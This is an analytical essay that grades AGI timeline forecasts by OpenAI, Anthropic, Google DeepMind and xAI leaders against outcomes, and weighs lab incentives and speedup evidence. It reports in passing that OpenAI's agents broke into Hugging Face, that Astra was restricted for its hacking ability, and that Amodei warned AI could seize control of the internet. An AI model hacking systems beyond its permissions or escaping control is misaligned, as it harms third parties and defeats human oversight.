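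In March, well before the deadline, OpenAI described the intern as a system that handles tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). In July, senior researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In August, Pachocki said the intern was Astra, a model OpenAI hadn't yet released, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

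The formal announcement came on September 6 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also published data on how its researchers use agents:

| Measure | Finding | Limits of the measure |
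|---|---|---|
| Spending on agents | Over $600 a day for the median researcher and over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Uses the prices customers pay; "researchers" include managers and infrastructure staff |
| Running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August | Counts hours, not results |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | OpenAI also had much more compute |
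| Success on delegated tasks | Generally rose from January to July | An AI classifier judged the results; the analysis leaves out uncertain cases |
| Human help | Over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed at least one intervention | Leaves out uncertain cases |
| High-level planning | A minimal share of what agents write | Measures text, not the value of the decisions |

The running-time figure doesn't measure research output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of output for every day that humans work. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, also cautioned against reading the figure as three extra researchers for every human. The spending data show that people use the agents unevenly, with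 a researcher at the 90th percentile spending about 12 times as much as the median one.

OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks. It also named compute as a constraint that may matter more as the others ease. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

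OpenAI probably met its goal by its own definition, but that definition sets no minimum success rate and allows any amount of human direction. Patwardhan said that the models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. If the true share is below half, the 50% time horizon for unaided work on these tasks is less than a day, well short of "a few days". The system can handle longer tasks when a person corrects its mistakes, which is also how most labs would manage a human intern. The September definition also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Altman's original version, so OpenAI's data can't show whether the intern needed that much hardware.

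The harder goal, an automated researcher, is still 15 months away. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress". The AI Futures Project made a more aggressive forecast in November. It expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

Deliberate slowdowns could delay AGI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In August it further restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Pachocki expects that a loss of confidence in monitoring will increasingly slow progress, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common.

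The August restriction also shows how easily a lab can move compute around such limits. In the following week, the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the loss. For those percentages to fit together, Astra-class models must have been using about a quarter of the GPUs beforehand:

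0.85 × 59.2% / 17.2% = 2.9 GPUs on other models for each one on Astra

Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model may delay that model much more than it slows the lab's overall research.

### Has OpenAI already announced AGI?

OpenAI's executives have several times come close to saying that AGI has arrived. In a 2026 *Forbes* profile, quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

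In August, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) reported what three of OpenAI's leaders said about how close the company was to AGI. Chief research officer Mark Chen thought it was 80% of the way there. President Greg Brockman suggested that people might later remember this period as the moment AGI arrived. Altman said OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

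OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Brockman told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), though he left it to others to decide whether the model qualified as AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had trained the model in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. But Android Authority noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

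Brockman's statement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement three days later. If Astra is generally smarter than humans, it should be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Yet OpenAI called its system an intern and put the automated researcher 18 months away. The company's 2018 charter sets an even higher standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model that needs help on more than half of the 4-to-8-hour research tasks it completes is not highly autonomous at this kind of work, even if it is much faster than a person.

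In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. A declaration now has fewer consequences because the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that on December 2 Altman described the next class of models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but he didn't offer a test for that either.

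### Anthropic: powerful AI and 90% of code

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer the way a remote worker does, spend days or weeks on a task by itself, and run as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer.

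Three months later, in an essay on export controls, he linked the date to compute. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Those resources have arrived roughly on schedule, since Anthropic alone now spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. A lack of compute on the scale he described therefore won't explain it if powerful AI hasn't appeared by the end of 2027.

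In March 2025, Anthropic gave a date in its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. In its public summary, the company said it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, it said more cautiously that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined them almost as Amodei's essay had, including the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. The company also urged the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027, so it treated energy for data centers as urgent on the same schedule.

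The period given in the summary ends in a few months. In October 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's AI still couldn't contribute much by itself to the most important parts of model training. A system at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in computer science should be able to, so Anthropic's models didn't yet meet the company's definition. But the acceleration METR found makes an early 2027 arrival harder to dismiss than it was a year ago.

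Amodei's best-known missed deadline concerns programming. On March 10, 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still need to specify what the code should do.

AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed, which is right if the claim covers all programmers. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Even the figure for Anthropic is uncertain, since a spokesperson told *Fortune* in January 2026 that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of its share of the work, because AI can write most of the lines while people still decide what to build and check the result.

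| Said | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Met, on a loose reading |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | Open |
| January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things is most likely in 2026–2027 | Open |
| March 2025 (company) | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
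| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Late at Anthropic, missed for programmers in general |
| March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code within twelve months | Missed |
| January 2026 | AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | Open until January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI in much less than five years | Open |

Anthropic's staff have reported large gains from AI, but people there still direct most of the research. The January 2026 claim about software engineers therefore has only weeks left to come true.

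In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at about 90%. He was less confident in his hunch that it would take one to three years. The two forecasts are compatible, but the second gets far more attention.

### Google DeepMind: 2028 and "five to ten years"

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for longer than any other lab leader. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that the most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and that the mean of his forecast was 2028. He used a log-normal distribution, so those two values imply a median of about 2027. In an October 2023 interview with Patel he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

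Legg's reasoning began with compute. Around 2000 he read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and became convinced that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He thought this growth would make algorithms that could use both more valuable, so researchers would look for them. He expected that by the 2020s models could be trained on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. That part of the forecast has clearly come true.

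In December 2025 Legg again gave even odds for 2028, this time for what he called "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. He expected "full AGI", which would match even exceptional human abilities, to take longer. The minimal version is close to how he had described AGI in 2023, so he hasn't obviously weakened his definition to keep the date. The forecast is still open, and a single outcome can't show whether the odds were right, because an event given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time.

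Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives later dates and defines AGI more strictly, as a system that shows all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity. In March 2025 he said AGI would start to emerge in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That May, at Google's developer conference, he predicted it would arrive just after 2030, while Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted just before. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. AI Forecast Ledger lists his five-to-ten-year forecast as pending.

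Hassabis's forecast depends less on compute than Amodei's. He has argued that labs should scale as far as they can because scaling will be at least a key part of AGI, but that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. Ten times more compute would bring his predicted date closer only if it also helped researchers find those breakthroughs.

In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, the company itself called it plausible that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks would arrive by 2030. This definition could be tested in principle, but "plausible" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

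### xAI: Elon Musk's moving date

Musk was predicting superhuman AI before he founded xAI in 2023. Most of his claims compare AI with people in general and name no particular task:

| Said | Claim | Falls due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| May 2022 | Surprising if there is no AGI by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | 2028–2029 | Open |
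| November 2023 | AI that can write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's or discover new physics in less than three years | November 2026 | Too vague |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
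| October 2025 | A 10% and rising chance that xAI's Grok 5 achieves AGI | No date | Too vague |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 | 2031 | Open |

The November 2023 claim at least includes examples of what an AI would do, but they are hard to judge. Critics won't agree on whether a novel is as good as Rowling's, and "new physics" could mean anything from a small result to a new fundamental theory.

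Musk's April 2024 claim is the most useful one for judging the effect of compute. In an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he said that a shortage of advanced chips was holding back xAI's training and that electricity would be the next constraint. xAI then overcame both constraints with Colossus 1, and trained Grok 3 with about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. The compute arrived sooner than most people in the industry thought possible, but there was still no AI smarter than the smartest human by April 2026.

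No other lab had such a system by then either, so Musk's forecast was wrong even if he meant it to cover any lab, and even if Grok trailed its rivals for reasons besides compute. OpenAI announced its research intern five months later.

### Tasks, labels and changing definitions

The labs' predictions about specific tasks have been more accurate than their predictions that AI would be smarter than people. Of the task predictions whose dates have passed, two came true on time: AI produced new insights in 2026 and reached OpenAI's intern level. Agents joined the workforce late, and by Amodei's account AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code about a month late. AI was not writing essentially all code by the predicted date. All three predictions of general superiority whose dates have passed also failed to come true on time.

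This is a small sample, and all three of the general claims came from Musk, so we can't tell whether such claims are harder to get right or Musk is a worse forecaster. A lab can also choose a task goal that it already expects to reach, as OpenAI may have done when it set the intern deadline only 11 months ahead. The lab also controls the models, the tests and the announcement.

Another way to compare forecasters is to check how far their predicted dates for AGI move as time passes. If a forecaster's date slips by 12 months every year, AGI always remains the same number of years away.

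| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier date | Later date | Slip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, even odds of AGI | 2027–2028 (said in 2011) | 2028 (said in 2025) | Almost none |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2030–2035 (said in March 2025) | Even odds by 2030 (said in January 2026) | None; moved earlier |
| Amodei, earliest date for powerful AI | 2026 (said in October 2024) | 2027 (said in January 2026) | About 10 months |
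| Musk, AI smarter than any person | End of 2025 (said in March 2024) | End of 2026 or 2027 (said in January 2026) | 7 to 13 months |

Amodei's later date comes from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. His slip is less damaging than it looks, because he was moving the earliest date he thought plausible and had always allowed for a much longer wait. Musk, by contrast, had called his own earlier date probable. Legg's forecast has barely moved in 14 years, but that doesn't prove skill. The evidence changed enormously in that time, so he may have been right early or may have updated too little.

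OpenAI's definitions of AGI have loosened most as its deadlines approached. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which economists could measure. Later statements used "generally smarter than humans", and by 2026 both Altman and Brockman were calling AGI a spiritual matter. Heath reported that Altman had already said in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that there would be a long way to go from AGI to superintelligence. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

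There is a fair case for dropping the term "AGI". AI abilities are so uneven that a model can solve open mathematics problems and still need help with an afternoon's research task, so no single threshold describes it well. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help design and build their successors. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI". The new label would be an improvement if it came with better tests, and OpenAI's post supplies some, including success rates and the number of human interventions. The company also supports legally requiring labs to track their progress publicly.

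Several forecasts reach their deadlines soon. Altman predicted internal AGI by December 31, but outsiders may never see the system, and he decides whether it qualifies. Anthropic's forecast window for powerful AI ends in early 2027. Outside researchers can check much more of that forecast, because Anthropic's written definition requires a model that can match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on its own for weeks.

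## How far should a lab's own timeline be trusted?

Lab leaders have predicted several dates that proved too early, but they aren't necessarily worse forecasters than everyone else. Over the past two years, most people outside the labs expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Labs, experts and superforecasters

In the broadest comparison so far, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Lab leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

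Some of the forecasts he checked had precise numbers:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
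| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts missed. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, just like one that goes from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two points next year will predict far too little progress.

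The rule of thumb fits the lab predictions that came true. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the code in six months, and by his own account this took about seven at Anthropic. Altman gave agents 12 months to start doing a large amount of work, which took about 17 at OpenAI. But a factor of one to three leaves a very wide range for longer forecasts. In January 2025 Altman expected AGI within four years. Under the rule, that means some time between January 2029 and January 2037. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long.

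The groups' forecasts are also harder to compare than they appear. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same numerical questions on the LEAP forecasting panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Lab leaders mostly made predictions in essays and interviews, where they could choose the subject and leave the wording vague. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing the labs' hype. He does report his own errors, including that two of his five formal forecasts were far too slow.

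The choice of period is a bigger problem, because AI progress sped up during these 18 months. Anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have scored well, with or without special knowledge, but would have scored badly if progress had slowed. Musk's record is a reason for caution, since his predictions of superhuman AI go back to 2020 and all those that have come due have failed.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

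People outside the labs could also forecast well if they took recent trends seriously. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analyzed the answers:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
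| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

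The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks in the table, because OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% soon after the survey opened, and AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks later. Even so, AI Digest's respondents did better than the LEAP panel. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of that panel, predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had for the end of 2025. The two groups may have started from different reference scores.

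AI Digest recruited these respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet this unusually optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold.

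AI researchers as a group were much further off on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

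Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which participants underestimated scores on three language model benchmarks, and superforecasters were furthest off. Their usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened, may explain this. It works well for elections and wars, which change slowly, but its forecasts lag behind a quantity that grows several-fold a year.

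The longer record is more mixed. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey, taken six years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their predictions were about right overall. Experts don't always underestimate AI, so a reader shouldn't automatically move their forecasts earlier.

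### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a useful comparison because it was written outside the labs (though Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI) but predicted progress as fast as the most optimistic lab leaders expected. It also contains many checkable numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario. For example, the scenario had an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, so by the simplest calculation the pace was one third.

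In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025.

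The overall figure depends on how the group combined its predictions. It averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon kept pace almost exactly with a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but it advanced at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The group was grading its own work, though it chose the less flattering average for the headline.

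More data raised the estimate to about 75% by July, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from the group's August update. These differences matter for the date. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. If the pace stays constant, the same event comes after:

- 49 months at 65%, or around May 2029
- 43 months at 75%, or around November 2028
- 36 months at 90%, or around April 2028

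In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff and got a later range, ending in mid-2030. By November, they judged that one of the lagging measures, the research speedup, had moved ahead of the scenario.

This record is better than most forecasters', and the people who made the predictions had no access to the labs' unreleased models. But the record covers the early part of the scenario, when AI was mostly a product that people used. The most important predictions are about what happens once AI does most of the research, and the dates for most of those have not yet arrived.

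### Nobody has scored the AGI forecasts

A forecaster can be right about benchmarks and revenue and still be wrong about AGI. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. If short timelines came from better insight into AI progress, people with short timelines should have been more accurate. The survey covered only one year and a handful of questions, though, so it can't rule out a modest advantage.

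People can also agree on the benchmarks and disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, and he and Lifland disagree mainly because they differ on how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward it. RE-Bench shows why people can reasonably differ on this. Its AI research problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas research at a lab involves millions of lines of code and many simultaneous tasks. AI passed the human experts' score in 2025, but people still directed most of the labs' research a year later.

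Revenue is a closer measure of usefulness, since customers pay for work they value. Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The revenue figures count against the second half of that remark, but they don't show that AGI is close. A company can earn $100 billion a year from AI that does part of many people's jobs but can't do all of anyone's. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

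Given the recent record, a lab leader's prediction about next year's benchmarks or products deserves more weight than a superforecaster's. Anyone who put AGI far in the future because they thought AI wouldn't soon be able to do hard mathematics should also move that date earlier. But neither conclusion establishes how many steps remain between today's systems and AGI.

### What the labs know

A lab knows how its unreleased models perform, how its research projects are going, and how much compute it will have next year. Outsiders sometimes can't even tell what has already happened. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, their best guess was that no leading company had run a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5, but they couldn't rule one out.

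The value of this knowledge is easy to overstate. If a lab keeps its best model private for three months, outsiders who extend the trend have already allowed for that model. Seeing it changes the forecast only if the model is better or worse than the trend predicts. Knowing the lab's plans for compute helps a little more. Suppose a lab will have twice as much training compute next year as outsiders expect, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The extra compute is worth:

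log 2 / log 15 = 0.26 years, or about 3 months

That correction is useful for an 18-month forecast but hardly matters for a ten-year one. The labs also misjudge their own needs. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in its October prospectus that it had underestimated how much compute it would need.

Inside information is most valuable when the trend changes, because a lab may see the change months before it shows up in released models. The clearest case is METR's study of Anthropic this autumn, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. These forecasters already followed the public data closely, so the labs evidently have information that should change people's forecasts. But the forecasters were responding to METR's findings about the pace of research. Amodei's predictions of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027,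 which he had been making for almost two years, had not had the same effect.

According to Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. Lab leaders also disagree despite having access to the same kind of information. Hassabis gives even odds of AGI by 2030, while Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one to two years away. Part of that gap comes from their definitions, and most of the rest must come from judgment, since both can see what the best unreleased models do.

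### Reasons to discount

The labs also gain from the belief that AGI is near. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Fortune (2026) called investor demand relentless. Investors pay such prices because they expect enormous profits later. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. That plan would be worth much less to an investor who thought self-improving AI was 20 years away.

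Short timelines also help labs with governments. Anthropic gave its date for powerful AI in the same document in which it urged the White House to secure more electricity for AI. Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration, Altman told him that the industry would deliver AGI during his term, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*. Axios also points out that a date a few years away is convenient because it is close enough to be exciting, but most people will have forgotten the promise by the time it arrives, so a leader can make it again.

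Google DeepMind's parent company can pay for AI out of its other profits, while the companies run by Altman, Amodei and Musk have needed large amounts of outside money. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, gives later dates for AGI than the other three. The need to raise money may lead them to give earlier dates, but four people are too few to show this, and Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI could also explain the difference.

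Sincere belief doesn't solve the problem, because people choose where to work partly by what they believe. Suppose 20% of qualified engineers think AGI will arrive within three years, and that they are five times as likely as the others to join a lab. Their share of the lab's staff is then:

(0.20 × 5) / (0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1) = 56%

More than half of the staff would expect AGI within three years, even if nobody had learned anything from working there. The share would rise further if people left when they stopped believing this. Hiring also gives leaders a reason to talk about short timelines, since an engineer who thinks the next three years will decide the future of AI has a strong reason to work at a leading lab during them.

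Labs also have some reasons not to predict early dates. A lab that calls its technology dangerous and imminent invites regulation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists a conflict with the Pentagon and possible nationalization among the political risks facing the company. Labs have also promised extra safety measures once their models can speed up AI research by a certain amount, which gives them a reason to report a smaller speedup. An incentive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it does make it less informative, because the lab might have said the same thing even if it weren't true.

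### Reported and measured speedups

People's accounts of how much AI helps them are an important part of the evidence for short timelines. METR tested the reliability of such accounts in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach recounts in a post on the trial.

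If "20% faster" means taking 20% less time, the developers thought AI multiplied their speed by 1/0.80 = 1.25. The measured factor was 1/1.19 = 0.84, so AI actually slowed them down. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

Better tools have probably reversed the result. METR (2026) ran a second experiment in late 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI. Newly recruited developers took 4% less:

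| Group | Change in time taken | 95% interval | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | – | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Someone who relies on AI won't want to do half of their tasks without it, so the people who gain most tend not to take part. This kind of experiment gets harder to run as AI improves, and METR is changing the design.

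Surveys avoid that difficulty but depend on people's impressions. In METR's 2026 survey of AI users, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. This suggests that people overstate the gain when they haven't thought about how such estimates go wrong.

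If Anthropic's staff overstated their gains by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers, the fourfold gain they reported in April would shrink to about 2.7-fold, which is still large. But that factor comes from 16 people using much weaker tools on unpaid projects they knew extremely well, and nobody has measured it at a lab. The error might have grown along with the reported gain, or disappeared as people learned what AI is good at.

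Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse, framed the questions poorly, and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

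METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic benefited here from its staff saying that AI could *not* yet replace them, while a company seeking investors benefits from the opposite answer. The lab chooses the questions and the wording in both cases, so it is safest to look for measurements that outsiders have made or at least checked.

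### Does legal liability make the dates more credible?

Lab leaders risk little by being wrong in an interview, but a company takes a larger risk when it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, buyers can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, contains an untrue statement of an important fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. According to Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11*, buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the statement.

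A "safe harbor" in American law protects companies from many private suits over forecasts if they label each forecast as one and name the factors that could prove it wrong. Without those warnings, an investor still has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. But the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

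Companies going public leave out forecasts such as a date for AGI, though one in an IPO document might seem unusually trustworthy. Rose (2022), in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, explains that these companies don't share their projections because the legal risk is too great. Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes its warning that models might improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The warning gives no date, but Amodei had put one on a similar danger a month earlier, when he warned in public that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in six to 12 months.

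A company would not necessarily be liable for giving an honest date that turned out wrong. In a 2015 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because events disprove it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can still be liable if it didn't believe the opinion or left out important facts about how it formed that opinion. Anthropic could therefore have included a forecast for powerful AI, but it might then have had to disclose the internal evidence for and against that forecast.

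Warnings in a prospectus are also weak evidence of a company's timeline, because a company loses very little by warning about something that never happens but may be sued if it fails to mention a risk. Courts also recognize the "bespeaks caution" principle, under which clear warnings can protect a forecast even without the safe harbor. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) recommends including such warnings in any offering document. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk section is almost 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's. Its mention of runaway AI shows that the lawyers considered the risk worth covering, but doesn't show how soon the company expects it.

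Liability makes the document's factual claims more believable. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. The company had made similar claims in interviews for over a year, but now investors could sue if they are false. But the statement doesn't include the numbers a forecaster needs.

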